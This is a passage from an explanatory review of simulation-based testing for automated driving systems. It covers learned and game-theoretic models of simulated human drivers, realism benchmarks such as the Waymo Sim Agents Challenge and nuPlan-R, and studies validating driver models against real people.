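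The open-source planner FrenetiX, one of the systems under test, computes a new plan in every cycle even if nothing has happened. EVITA therefore compares the positions in successive plans at the same future moments and adds up the differences. Suppose the ego vehicle planned to be 10, 20 and 30 m further on after one, two and three seconds, and now plans to be 9, 16 and 21 m further on at those moments. The differences add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 m, and EVITA counts a change of plan if this total exceeds a threshold. Apollo, the other system under test, attaches a reason to each new plan, which EVITA can read. EVITA's definition is looser than that of Markkula and colleagues, because only one vehicle has to change its plan and a red light can be the cause.

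EVITA classifies each change by its direction and size, such as "further back and to the left". It then uses an evolutionary search with three goals: many interactions, interactions unlike those in earlier scenarios, and few vehicles. The search varies the number of vehicles, their starting positions and destinations, and the timing of traffic lights. In the FrenetiX tests, it also varies starting speeds. The search favours scenarios that no other scenario beats on all three goals together, so it can keep a simple scenario with two vehicles alongside a complicated one with eight.

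In tests with FrenetiX on five highway and suburban road networks, EVITA triggered more interactions than DoppelTest. It found more kinds of collision on every network, where a kind is a combination of the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle, and more collisions in total on all but one. In tests with Apollo on a street in Sunnyvale, California, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, while DoppelTest found 30 of four kinds.

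The paper concludes that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit this conclusion, but the Apollo results do not. With Apollo, EVITA and DoppelTest triggered similar numbers of interactions, and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied, yet EVITA found over three times as many kinds of collision. Some other difference between the programs must explain that result. The Sunnyvale street had one intersection with traffic lights and one with stop signs, so Apollo never had to negotiate a crossing without lights or signs.

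A collision between two copies of an ADS is easier to interpret than one between an ADS and a scripted car, because the software under test contributed to it unless the starting positions made it unavoidable. But two copies may avoid colliding only because they share a rule that human drivers do not follow, such as always letting the nearer car go first.

### Drivers who are distracted or change their minds

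Tian and colleagues argue that a level-2 driver is a more realistic challenge than one who acts at random, because the level-2 driver has a reason to be aggressive. If an ADS crashes among such drivers, it has a problem worth fixing, though even an ADS that copes with them may still fail when a driver has no consistent plan.

Suppose the ego vehicle holds 10 m/s while the other driver, 32 m from the conflict zone, brakes at 2.5 m/s² for one second while looking for a street name, then accelerates at 3 m/s² without having noticed the ego vehicle. After the first second, the other driver appears to be giving way. If the other car stayed at its new speed of 7.5 m/s, it would reach the zone at 4.1 seconds, half a second after the ego vehicle had left. Because it accelerates, it arrives at 3.2 seconds and the two vehicles collide. To stop before the zone by braking at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle would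 have to respond within 0.75 seconds of the other driver starting to accelerate.

The update rule in Tian and colleagues' adaptive controller shows how little time there is to correct a wrong belief about a driver. The controller starts with equal belief in levels 1 and 2. If four actions in a row match a level-1 driver, its belief in level 1 rises to 77%. If the driver then accelerates like a level-2 driver, that belief falls to 53% after one step and 40% after two. The controller would therefore need half a second to judge level 2 more likely, which leaves a quarter of a second before it has to brake.

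In the simulated traffic, drivers keep the same level of reasoning throughout an episode and take every nearby car into account, so none can overlook the ego vehicle. If one real driver in 100 were distracted and the ADS crashed with one in ten of those, it would crash with 0.1% of the drivers it encountered from this cause alone, and running more of these episodes would not reveal it.

Testers can add such lapses to a strategic driver model by giving each driver a small chance of failing to notice the ego vehicle, as the Michigan researchers did in their crash-rate test, or by letting drivers change level during a run. They then have to decide how often lapses happen and what drivers do when they realise their mistake. Recordings offer little help, because crashes and near-crashes are very rare in any dataset of real traffic (Markkula, 2021). Markkula suggests combining models learned from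 traffic data with models of how people perceive and decide, and with controlled experiments. *Behavioural models explaining and predicting transparent negotiations* (2023), from the European research project SHAPE-IT, found that many important questions about modelling these encounters remained unanswered.

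## Simulated road users learned from traffic data

Somebody has to choose the payoffs or level of reasoning for a game-theoretic driver. Researchers can instead train a neural network to drive the simulated cars, either on recordings of real traffic or by trial and error. Each method has typical faults. A tester who does not know them may blame the ADS for a crash that the simulated driver caused, or pass an ADS that avoided crashes only because simulated drivers compensated for its mistakes.

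### Imitating recorded drivers

In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, each training example pairs a recorded situation s with the action a that the driver took. Training adjusts the network π to minimise the average difference between its actions and the recorded ones:

average loss = (1/N) × sum of loss(π(s), a)

Suppose the recorded driver at the crossing braked at 2.5 m/s² and the network brakes at 2.0 m/s². This example adds only 0.25 to a squared-error loss. But after two seconds the simulated car is 1 m ahead of the recorded one and 1 m/s faster. The network must now act in a situation that no recorded driver was in, so its next error is likely to be larger, and errors build up over the run. One remedy that Rahmani and colleagues describe is to let the network drive, ask an expert what to do in the situations it gets into, and add the answers to the training data. This takes a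 lot of the expert's time, because the expert has to answer again after each round of training.

Recordings also show only what drivers did, not what they would have done if the ego vehicle had behaved differently. If drivers at a junction nearly always slow down at the same spot, the network may learn to slow down there regardless of cross traffic. The simulated driver would then give way to an ego vehicle that pulls out when it shouldn't, and the ADS would seem safer than it is. Rahmani and colleagues call this reliance on passive recordings perhaps the most pervasive challenge in the methods they review. It also affects the next two kinds of model.

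### Predicting movements one token at a time

A token model divides driving into short standard movements, called motion tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) trained a version of SMART, a widely used token model, with 1,024 motion tokens that each last half a second.

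Training maximises the probability that the model gives to the recorded token. Suppose that in 100 similar encounters, 70 drivers braked at 2.5 m/s² and 30 held their speed. Behaviour cloning with squared error would predict the average, 1.75 m/s², although no driver braked at that rate. A token model can learn to give braking a probability of 70% and holding speed 30%, and the simulator then picks an action at random with those probabilities. Hagedorn and colleagues instead chose the most probable token every time, to make runs repeatable. In this example, their simulated driver would always brake, and the ADS would never meet one that held its speed.

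A single unlikely token can put a car in an implausible position, and the tokens that follow then increase the error. SMART's training therefore shifts cars slightly off their recorded paths so that the network learns to recover. Rahmani and colleagues point out another weakness in some token models, which choose road users' movements one after another within each step. Such a model chooses the first road user's movement without information about what the others will do in that step, but has all the other movements available when it chooses the last.

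### Removing noise from random paths

A diffusion model is trained on recorded paths with random noise added. The network estimates the noise, and training minimises the squared error of that estimate. In the recorded encounter, the other car has travelled 15 m after two seconds. If the added noise is 3 m, the network receives 18 m, along with the map and the rest of the scene. If it estimates the noise as 2 m, the squared error is 1 m². To generate traffic, the simulator starts from noise and removes the estimated noise in several rounds until plausible paths for all the cars remain.

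The traffic model in *nuPlan-R* assigns each car a separate noise level for each moment, so the program can insert the ego vehicle's latest position with little noise and let the other cars' paths adapt to it.

These models need several network evaluations for every simulated step, so large test campaigns need a lot of computation, and small inconsistencies still accumulate over long runs. A tester can steer the process, for example away from collisions, but this makes collisions less likely without ruling them out.

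### Learning by self-play

Self-play needs no recordings. Copies of a network drive among one another, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to maximise a total reward, such as points for reaching a destination minus a penalty for crashing. Training includes the situations that result from the network's own mistakes, so errors build up less.

Simulated road users trained by reinforcement learning among copies of themselves tend to drive well but not like people. Because the copies react identically, they could learn to cross a junction 0.2 seconds apart, which is safe among themselves but which no human driver would attempt. Small changes in the reward can also produce a very different driving style. Researchers therefore add a penalty for departing from recorded human driving.

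### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

Waymo set up a public contest to measure how realistic such models are. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe the procedure:

1. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene with its map and traffic signals.
2. Their model simulates the next eight seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, including Waymo's own car. It produces 32 different futures.
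3. The organisers calculate nine quantities. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and the same two for turning), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, time to collision and collisions), and two concern the map (distance to the road edge and leaving the road).
4. For each quantity, they make a histogram of the values in the 32 futures and look up the probability it gives to the recorded values.
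5. The realism score is the average of the nine results, with collisions and road departures counted twice.

Suppose the other car drove at 10 m/s for half of the recorded eight seconds and at 5 m/s for the other half. If a model's simulated car spends 80% of the time at 10 m/s and 20% at 5 m/s, those speeds get probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model's speed score is their geometric mean, √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Even 32 exact copies of the recording would score only √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, because the histogram ignores when each speed occurred. Exact copies reached a combined score of 0.722 in 2023, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical upper limit.

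The organisers have since revised the calculation. The 2023 winner reported a score of 0.517 in *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), but its two variants score 0.636 and 0.645 on the revised leaderboard. A newer score above 0.722 therefore does not mean a model is more realistic than the recording.

Recent realism scores are around 0.75. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports 0.68 for pure self-play, 0.725 for self-play with a little human data, and 0.755 for a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving. The SMART drivers scored highest but crashed more often and completed fewer trips than the self-play drivers. A tester who chose the traffic model with the highest realism score would therefore have to filter out more crashes that were not the ego vehicle's fault.

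The 2023 results also show how errors build up. One prediction network scored 0.575 when it made a new plan every 0.5 seconds but 0.338 when it did so every 0.1 seconds, because it then had to work from its own slightly wrong output five times as often. Another entry replanned every two seconds, which helps the score, but a simulated driver moving at 10 m/s can then travel 20 m before responding to the ego vehicle's braking.

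### Reactions that the score leaves out

Entrants' models control Waymo's car as well as all other road users, so the challenge does not test how simulated drivers respond to an independent ADS. A model that controls every car can coordinate their movements to avoid collisions. Some entrants also discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this could remove crashes caused by the automated vehicle and make it look safer than it is. The challenge adds no new road users during a run, so a car hidden at the start cannot come into view.

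*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how simulated drivers react when the ego vehicle departs from its recorded path. It uses 2,636 scenes from the nuPlan recordings, with changes such as another turn, a shifted position in the road or a different speed. In log replay, at least one car hits the ego vehicle in 83% of these scenes, so the simulated drivers have to respond. The test counts collisions for which the simulated drivers are at fault, along with near misses, driving off the road and physically impossible movements.

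None of these measures penalises a simulated driver for giving way too readily. A model whose drivers stop whenever the ego vehicle comes near could score very well, even though it would hide an ADS's mistakes. The ego vehicle's path is also fixed in advance, so the test covers only how the simulated drivers respond to it.

### Trajectory error and driving quality

Many researchers still rate traffic models by average displacement error, the average distance between simulated and recorded positions. In their April 2026 literature survey, Rahmani and colleagues conclude that such measures correlate poorly with the quality of closed-loop simulation.

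In the challenge, for example, the 2023 winner had an average error of 3.9 m, while a lower-ranked model had 2.1 m. A simulated driver who goes first where the recorded driver gave way ends up far from the recorded position, but may be just as realistic. The error of the closest of the 32 futures was a better guide, because it requires only one future to be close to the recording.

The same problem affects planners. In the results that Hagedorn and colleagues collected, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scores 42 out of 100 in open-loop tests and 93 in closed-loop simulation. A related learned planner, PDM-Open, scores 86 in open-loop tests and 50 in closed-loop simulation.

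### How the traffic changes a planner's score

The nuPlan benchmark originally offered either log replay or simulated cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule. Pedestrians and cyclists do not respond in either. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, explains that this is because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

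Montali and colleagues consider replayed drivers too aggressive, because they never change course, and rule-based ones too accommodating. A rule-based car behind the ego vehicle is accommodating, since it leaves a large gap and brakes early. But it responds only to what is ahead in its own lane. In a junction scene in *nuPlan-R*, a rule-based car takes the right of way every time, without negotiating with the ego vehicle.

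Even replacing replayed cars with rule-based ones changes test results. In *CaRL* (2025), this lowered the score of Diffusion Planner, which imitates recorded drivers, from 90 to 83 out of 100. The score of CaRL's own planner, which learned by reinforcement learning among rule-based cars, fell only from 91.3 to 90.6.

Hagedorn and colleagues then replaced the rule-based cars with SMART drivers and tested 13 planners and a replay of the recorded human driving. A run's score combines progress, comfort and time to collision, and drops to zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision or leaves the road. On 1,090 ordinary scenes, nearly all scores fell, by up to eight points, but the order hardly changed. *nuPlan-R* made a similar comparison with diffusion-based drivers. Both studies used the same set of difficult scenes, called Test14-hard:

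| Ego vehicle | Rule-based traffic → SMART (Hagedorn and colleagues) | Rule-based traffic → diffusion model (*nuPlan-R*) |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| PlanTF, imitation | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner, imitation | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| Replay of the human driver | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |

The two studies report closely matching results with rule-based traffic but different results when learned drivers replace it. PDM-Closed still outperforms both imitation planners among SMART drivers but falls behind both in *nuPlan-R*. *nuPlan-R* presents its result as evidence that tests in rule-based traffic understate how well learned planners perform.

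A likely reason for the disagreement is that in *nuPlan-R* only the cars interacting most with the ego vehicle respond, while the rest replay their recordings. This keeps the traffic close to the original scene, which favours an ego vehicle that drives as the recorded human did. That advantage would explain why the replayed human gained 17 points, and it fits Diffusion Planner's higher score in pure log replay. Neither study compared its ranking with the planners' performance on real roads, so the results show that the choice of traffic model affects the ranking, but not which ranking is right.

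Scores changed most in the scenes that tested lane changes in dense traffic. With SMART drivers, CaRL fell from 66 to 29 and two imitation planners fell from 61 to zero, while the simplest rule-based planner rose from fourth place to first with a score of 53. There were only ten such scenes, and Hagedorn and colleagues note that a lane change was often impossible in them, so a planner could do well by staying in its lane. Even so, a developer who had tested only among rule-based cars would not have seen these failures. *Driving is a Game* (2025) has since also used SMART drivers to test a planner.

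### A model for urban intersections

*A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a driver model with three main parts, designed for intersections.

**Field of view.** The program calculates which vehicles the driver can see and gives hidden ones no weight in the driver's decision, so a driver behind a van cannot react to a car beyond it. As described, only vehicles block the view, which means the model would not reproduce how the hedge blocks the view at the crossing.

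One program lets a tester choose a simulated car's driving style. It contains several small networks, called experts, that each predict the car's next movement, and it averages the predictions of those that suit the situation. During training, it adds an expert when none fits and removes experts it never uses. The tester sets the style by selecting a set of experts. In one scene, the car took a wide, fast turn with one style and a tighter, slower turn with another.

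A further network makes small corrections to each movement. It learns through reinforcement learning: the program generates a group of continuations of the same scene, and the network learns from those whose reward is above the group's average. The reward is higher when five characteristics of an encounter have values that are common in the recordings: the time to collision and the closing speed when the driver begins to adjust speed, the same two measures when the adjustment ends, and how long the adjustment lasts. Coming too close to other vehicles or to the road's boundaries lowers the reward.

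Hu and colleagues tested the model on INTERACTION, a collection of traffic recordings from several countries. For each characteristic, they measured the difference between the simulated and recorded distributions, where zero means the two are identical.

| At one US intersection | SMART | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, start of adjustment | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| Closing speed, start | 0.053 | 0.031 |
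| Duration of adjustment | 0.423 | 0.254 |
| Time to collision, end | 0.057 | 0.025 |
| Closing speed, end | 0.214 | 0.028 |
| Average position error | 0.59 m | 0.57 m |

The two models have almost the same position error but differ greatly in how encounters end, which is further evidence against relying on trajectory error. In encounters with a blocked view, adding the field of view reduced the difference in duration from 0.646 to 0.317. A version trained only at another intersection still did better than SMART on all five characteristics.

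However, the comparison gives the new model an advantage, because its reward uses the same five characteristics as the test and the SMART baseline received placeholder map data instead of the real map. Hu and colleagues haven't yet used their drivers to test an ADS, so it is unclear how the drivers would respond to one that behaves unlike the people in the recordings.

### Ordinary traffic and rare mistakes

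A model that reproduces traffic faithfully will rarely produce a crash, and learned models tend to produce even fewer of the mistakes that lead to crashes. Most of their training examples show common behaviour, and the realism score does little to correct this. If one recorded scene in 10,000 contains a collision, a model whose drivers never collide loses at most 2/11 × 1/10,000, or about 0.00002, from its combined score. By comparison, the gap between self-play with and without human data was 0.045.

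Several entrants in the 2023 challenge deliberately minimised collisions. Montali and colleagues describe this as "trimming the tail of the distribution", since real traffic includes distracted drivers. Hu and colleagues set out to reproduce dangerous encounters, but their reward may work against that aim by favouring common ones. If 40% of recorded encounters start with a time to collision of three to four seconds and 1% start below one second, the reward for this characteristic is 40 times as large for the common kind, even before the penalty for closeness.

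Making mistakes more common in training would produce more crashes, but the crash rate would then be unrealistic unless the tester reweighted the runs. NeuralNDE, published in 2023 by Yan, Zou and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Michigan crash-rate tests, was an early attempt to simulate crashes at a realistic rate. It models ordinary driving and dangerous events, and adjusts how often each occurs to match real statistics. Because it handles behaviour and frequency separately, a tester can correct the frequency without retraining everything. It still needs enough data on dangerous events to model them, and matching their frequency doesn't ensure that their causes are realistic.

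Rahmani and colleagues, like Markkula, favour building the causes of mistakes, such as slow reactions or limited attention, into learned models. A simulated driver who cannot see past a van may then pull out in front of the ego vehicle, even though no one has set a rate for that mistake. The rate would depend on how often vans block the view and how carefully drivers edge forward when they cannot see, both of which researchers can measure.

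## Checking simulated drivers against real people

A driver model can match people in one respect and be wrong in another. At a crossing, it might brake as hard as real drivers do but give way to cars that they would not let through. Testers therefore have to decide which features of human driving matter for their test and compare the model with people on each one.

### Five comparisons

| What testers compare | Question at the crossing | Error that can go unnoticed |
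|---|---|---|
| Individual trajectories | Does the simulated car move like one recorded car? | A small position error that turns a near miss into a crash |
| Population distributions | Are speeds, gaps and braking rates as varied as in real traffic? | The right mix of behaviour, but in the wrong situations |
| Who goes first | Does the same car cross first as with real drivers? | The right order with a dangerously small gap |
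| Responses to a changed situation | If the ego vehicle edges forward, does the simulated driver do what a person would? | A wrong response to a change that nobody tried |
| People's judgement | Do people who meet the simulated driver find it natural and safe? | A danger that they cannot see |

Trajectory errors and the realism score in Waymo's contest mainly cover the first two rows. A model can do well on both and still mislead a tester. Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped at the crossing and edges forward to persuade other drivers to let it in. In town A, half the drivers always give way and the rest never do. In town B, every driver gives way half the time, at random. If each driver is recorded only once, the data look the same in both towns, with 50% giving way.

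Now the ego vehicle edges forward a second time in front of the same driver. In town A, everyone who refused the first time refuses again, so the share who have given way stays at 50%. In town B, half of those who refused now give way, which raises the share to 75%. An ADS that always pulls out after its second attempt would conflict with half of all drivers in town A but only a quarter in town B. To learn which town a model should resemble, researchers must observe the same driver more than once, but most traffic recordings show each driver only briefly.

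### First the manoeuvre, then how the driver performs it

*A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2022) proposes checking a driver model in two stages. The tactical stage covers which manoeuvre the model chooses, such as changing lanes or staying behind the car in front. The operational stage covers how the model performs that manoeuvre, for example how close it gets to other cars. The operational stage is limited to manoeuvres that people also make, because if the model does something people don't, such as driving off the road, how smoothly it does so hardly matters.

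They separate the stages because a single distance error can be small even when the model crashes. If a person passes another car with a metre to spare and the model drifts a metre sideways into it, the position error is only 1 m.

They tried the procedure on a driver model from an influential controller by Sadigh and colleagues. The controller uses the model to predict how people will respond to an automated vehicle, but the procedure would also suit a simulated road user. In the model, a driver aims for a preferred speed, the middle of a lane, a position on the road and distance from other cars. A learning program estimates from a recording how much weight each driver gives to these aims.

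The researchers extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left from the highD motorway recordings. The learning program failed on 2,302 of them and produced a model from each of the other 3,279. The researchers then put each model back into the situation it had learned from and gave it perfect knowledge of how the surrounding cars would move.

| What the model did | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 40.2% |
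| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed in its lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

If the failed attempts at learning count as failures of the model, it reproduced only 24% of the lane changes. Its speeds and distances did not match human driving either. The test was as easy as possible for the model in most respects, but the model planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, or about 6 m at the average speed. Planning further ahead might have prevented some of the collisions.

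Staying in the lane is not necessarily a mistake. The thesis *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* (Siebinga, 2024) compared how people responded to similar motorway scenes and found variation at both levels. Behind a slower car, some drivers braked and others changed lanes, and the amount of braking also differed. A fair tactical check would therefore compare how often the model and people choose each manoeuvre in similar situations. The 41.7% of models that crashed or left the road would fail that check too.

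### Two people in one simulator

Recordings cannot show what a driver would have done from a different starting position. In a human-in-the-loop simulator, a real person drives in the virtual traffic and researchers control how each encounter begins. These simulators range from a screen with game pedals to a full cockpit on a moving platform. In most of them, a program controls all the other road users. In *Simulation for All*, Azimi and Tavakoli (2025) reviewed simulators that put several real people in the same scene and found that most link only two. Two people are enough for two cars at the crossing, but not for the four-car stand-off in which every driver has another car on their right.

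*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) studied nine pairs of drivers whose lanes merged into one. Each driver saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled only the pedals. The cars approached at about 10 m/s, and neither had the right of way. The researchers told the drivers to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. The drivers wore headphones and could not see each other, so they could communicate only through the movement of their cars.

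The two cars started every run on a collision course. Each pair of drivers drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed ten times each, for a total of 990 runs. In ten of the combinations, one car had an advantage in position or speed. In five of those ten, the same car went first in every run that did not end in a collision, whichever pair was driving. A car that was ahead usually went first, but a faster car usually went second because it had mostly started further back.

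In the crossing, the ego vehicle starts 2 m closer to the conflict zone than the other car. With equal speeds and no bias towards either side, the fitted statistical model gives the ego vehicle a 91% chance of going first. Drivers who see the road through a windscreen would probably find such a small difference harder to judge.

When neither car had an advantage, the estimated chance that the left-hand driver went first ranged from 24% to 54% across the nine pairs. These pairs were more like town B than town A, where the chance would be close to 0% or 100%. But each pair met 110 times, so the two drivers may have learned each other's habits.

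These results also make traffic recordings harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues had labelled recorded drivers "rude" if they overtook a merging car and "courteous" if they let it in. Siebinga and colleagues reply that the cars' starting positions may explain much of that difference. A tester who used such labels to build a population of rude and courteous drivers could create town A by mistake.

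The speed traces also showed that drivers pressed a pedal by a fixed amount, held it, and changed it only at a few decision points. Many game-theoretic models assume instead that drivers continuously adjust their acceleration to get the best result. Such a model may still predict who goes first, but an ADS that infers intentions from small changes in speed would get more information from the simulated driver than from a real one.

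### Checking a model on three levels

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink then modelled these encounters in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023). Each simulated driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will be, based on that car's recent movement. The driver changes the plan when the estimated probability of a collision rises above a personal threshold. If the risk stays low for long enough, the driver returns to normal driving.

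The researchers simulated the same 990 runs and compared the model with people on pedal use, safety margins and the order of merging. The model's drivers collided 29 times and the people 28 times. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 m for the model and 4.5 m for people. The model also reproduced pairs in which one driver did nearly everything to avoid a crash.

The model was less accurate on individual gaps, making some small ones too large and some large ones too small. In one combination, a simulated driver accelerated, then switched to braking after the other driver had already begun to brake. In two of the ten runs it came to a complete stop, which no participant did. This error would matter in an ADS test, because the tester might see deadlocks that people would have avoided.

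The researchers set each driver's risk thresholds using the same runs they used to test the model, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The close match in collisions is more impressive than the match in pedal use, because the thresholds directly control how readily a driver acts. Finding out whether the model can predict behaviour it was not fitted to would require a new group of drivers or a new road layout.

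### Asking the driver in the other car

These comparisons don't show how an encounter feels to the person in it. Streubel, de Beaucorps and Nashashibi (2017), in *Evaluation of automated vehicle behavior in intersection scenarios*, asked 16 drivers to rate an automated car they met at an X-shaped intersection. A tester could have people rate a simulated human driver in the same way.

The automated car used a program described by de Beaucorps, Streubel and colleagues (2017) in *Decision-making for automated vehicles at intersections adapting human-like behavior*. They had recorded ten people each driving through 56 simulated encounters, discarded the risky runs and averaged the rest into typical speed profiles. About every 0.1 seconds, the program estimates the post-encroachment time (PET) for each profile, assuming that the other car will hold its speed. It rejects profiles whose PET is too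 short and follows the fastest one left, or stops if none is safe.

In Streubel and colleagues' study, an aggressive version of the car accepted a PET of 0.5 seconds, while a passive version required 1.5 seconds. The 1.5-second figure was the average for hurried drivers in an earlier study of left turns. Liu and colleagues cite work that treats a PET below one second as a serious conflict, so by that standard the aggressive version could cause one.

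Each of the 16 participants met both versions in six situations, with three starting positions for the automated car, which gave 576 crossings. The participant always drove straight on and had priority. The automated car went first in 235 crossings, 140 of them with the aggressive version. After each crossing, participants rated the other car's behaviour from 1 to 10 for naturalness and for risk, without being told that a computer was driving it.

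The average naturalness score was 7.3. Participants rated the aggressive version as less natural and riskier than the passive version, with average risk scores across the six situations of 3.1 to 4.9, compared with 1.9 to 3.7. No one rated a car with a human driver for comparison, so it is unclear whether a person would have scored 7 or 9 for naturalness. The significance tests treat the 576 crossings as independent observations, although they came from only 16 people.

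When the automated car went first, the correlation between PET and perceived risk was −0.42. Participants tended to find shorter gaps riskier, but PET accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their ratings (0.42² = 0.18). Streubel and colleagues conclude that ratings add information to the objective measure. They also suspect that some participants misunderstood the risk scale, which could have weakened the correlation.

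The PET record in turn showed a danger that participants were unlikely to reflect in their ratings. The program ignored the participant's car once it left the conflict zone, so the automated car often pulled in directly behind it. The aggressive version once touched the participant's car. The simulator had no mirrors, so participants could not see how close the automated car came behind them.

Participants were confused when the oncoming car, which had no indicators, stopped or turned left across their path. That situation received the lowest naturalness score, 5.9 with the aggressive version. The computer steered for the participants, and nothing blocked their view of the other car. Participants always had priority, so the study could not show how people negotiate a crossing where neither driver clearly has it.

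### Comparing an automated car with a human one

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (August 2025) supplies the missing human comparison. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov sort possible measures into four domains: the interaction's effect on the driver, the driver's perception of the other vehicle, the effort the interaction takes, and the automated vehicle's ability to interact. They recommend using some measures from each.

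The researchers tested this with 20 drivers, who were paired in a virtual-reality simulator with headsets. They drove on a motorway with a merging lane and a speed limit of 80 km/h, and took full control at the start of the merging lane. Each drove 40 test runs, half against the other participant and half against a version of Sadigh and colleagues' controller. The researchers told participants that they would drive only against each other, so that opinions about automation would not affect the results.

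| Domain | Measure | Result with the automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Feeling of safety, reported with buttons on the steering wheel | Drivers felt safe less often at the end of the merge |
| Perception | Questionnaire after the runs | 13 of 20 noticed differences between cars of different colours |
| Effort | Time spent looking at the other car | Longer, both on the motorway and on the ramp |
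| Ability | Collisions and who merged in front | Collisions in 3% of runs, against 1% between people |

The difference in collisions was not statistically significant, but with only 14 collisions, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The order of merging changed significantly only when the participant was on the ramp. On these measures alone, the automated car would have seemed about as capable as a human driver. Participants' comments were less favorable, and one wrote that the green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do".

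The other measures also have weaknesses. Scarì and colleagues treat a longer look as a sign of greater mental effort, but a driver may also watch a car longer out of curiosity. This simulator had no mirrors either, and turning their heads in a heavy headset tired the participants. The questionnaire asked about the cars' colours, which may have prompted people to remember differences. Still, the human comparison makes the result much easier to interpret than a naturalness score of 7.3. Researchers could check a driver model the same way, by secretly replacing one participant with it.

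### Do people treat automated vehicles differently?

Most traffic recordings show people interacting with other people, but an ADS test depends on how people treat an automated vehicle. A driver model could match recorded traffic in every comparison and still be wrong about how people behave around automated vehicles. In the earlier payoff table for the crossing, going is worthwhile only if the other driver gives way more than 94% of the time. If people learned that a robotaxi gives way 99 times in 100, they would have good reason to go first every time.

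There is some evidence of such changes. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, analysed recordings from Waymo and Lyft vehicles at intersections where every approach has a stop sign. They found 1,185 encounters between vehicles on crossing paths. The table gives the average PET.

| First to cross | Second to cross | Waymo recordings | Lyft recordings |
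|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 4.08 s | 4.68 s |
| Automated | Human | 3.83 s | 3.85 s |
| Human | Automated | 5.33 s | 7.35 s |

People crossed sooner behind an automated vehicle than behind another person, though in the Waymo recordings the difference could be due to chance. Their approach also required harder braking to avoid a collision, at 0.69 instead of 0.53 m/s² with Waymo and 0.88 instead of 0.61 m/s² with Lyft. All four values are gentle, far below the 2.5 m/s² in the running example. The paper suggests that drivers hesitated because they could not tell what the automated vehicle would do, but drivers who trusted it to move out of the way would produce much the same figures.

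The difference between the two companies matters at least as much for testers. A Lyft vehicle waited two seconds longer than a Waymo vehicle before crossing behind a person. If people adapt to the vehicles they meet, a driver model based on encounters with one company's cars may not suit another company's cars, or even the next version of the same software. The recordings also come from the automated vehicles' own sensors, so even the encounters between two people took place near an automated vehicle.

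Other studies find that people adapt only under some conditions. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) describes a field experiment in which drivers following an automated vehicle behaved differently only when they could recognise it as one. In another, 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps around automated vehicles. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues mention research in which only people who trusted the technology followed automated vehicles more closely. In the merging experiment by Scarì and colleagues, five of the 13 participants who noticed a difference took the initiative and seven became more cautious, so an average over those 12 people could show no change.

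Drivers' average following gap can also change when no individual driver's behaviour does. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 63 people who drove in a simulator with different shares of automated trucks. Participants spent 8% of their following time behind a truck when the share was 20%, and 48% when it was 80%. They left longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, but did not change their gap behind either type as the share rose. If they stayed 1.5 seconds behind cars and 2.0 seconds behind trucks, for example, their average gap would grow from 1.54 to 1.74 seconds, which an analyst could mistake for growing caution about automation.

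The objection is therefore sound, but the evidence does not support a single correction, such as making every simulated driver 10% bolder towards the ego vehicle. Drivers' habits may also keep changing for years as automated vehicles become common. A 2026 survey by Rahmani and colleagues found that few simulation methods represent this adaptation and that no large-scale recordings follow it over time. Until such recordings exist, a tester can run the crossing with several populations of simulated drivers, including one that gives way to the ego vehicle much less readily than to other cars, and report how far the results differ.

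### Driving where nobody can be hurt

Simulator experiments avoid part of this problem, because the same person can meet an automated car and a human-driven one in otherwise identical situations. But a participant who takes a risk in a simulator cannot be injured. Siebinga and colleagues (2022) add that simple simulators lack the feeling of acceleration and the way an approaching car seems to grow. They warn that people may drive differently even in realistic simulators, which are also expensive to use.

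In the merging experiment, participants had to wait 20 seconds after a collision. If a crash in the payoff table for the crossing meant losing 20 seconds instead of 100, going would be the better choice whenever the other driver gives way more than 75% of the time, rather than 94%, so a driver who cared only about time would take far greater risks. The participants were less reckless than that, but still crashed in 28 of 990 runs, about one in 35. Every run started on a collision course, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often people crash in ordinary traffic.

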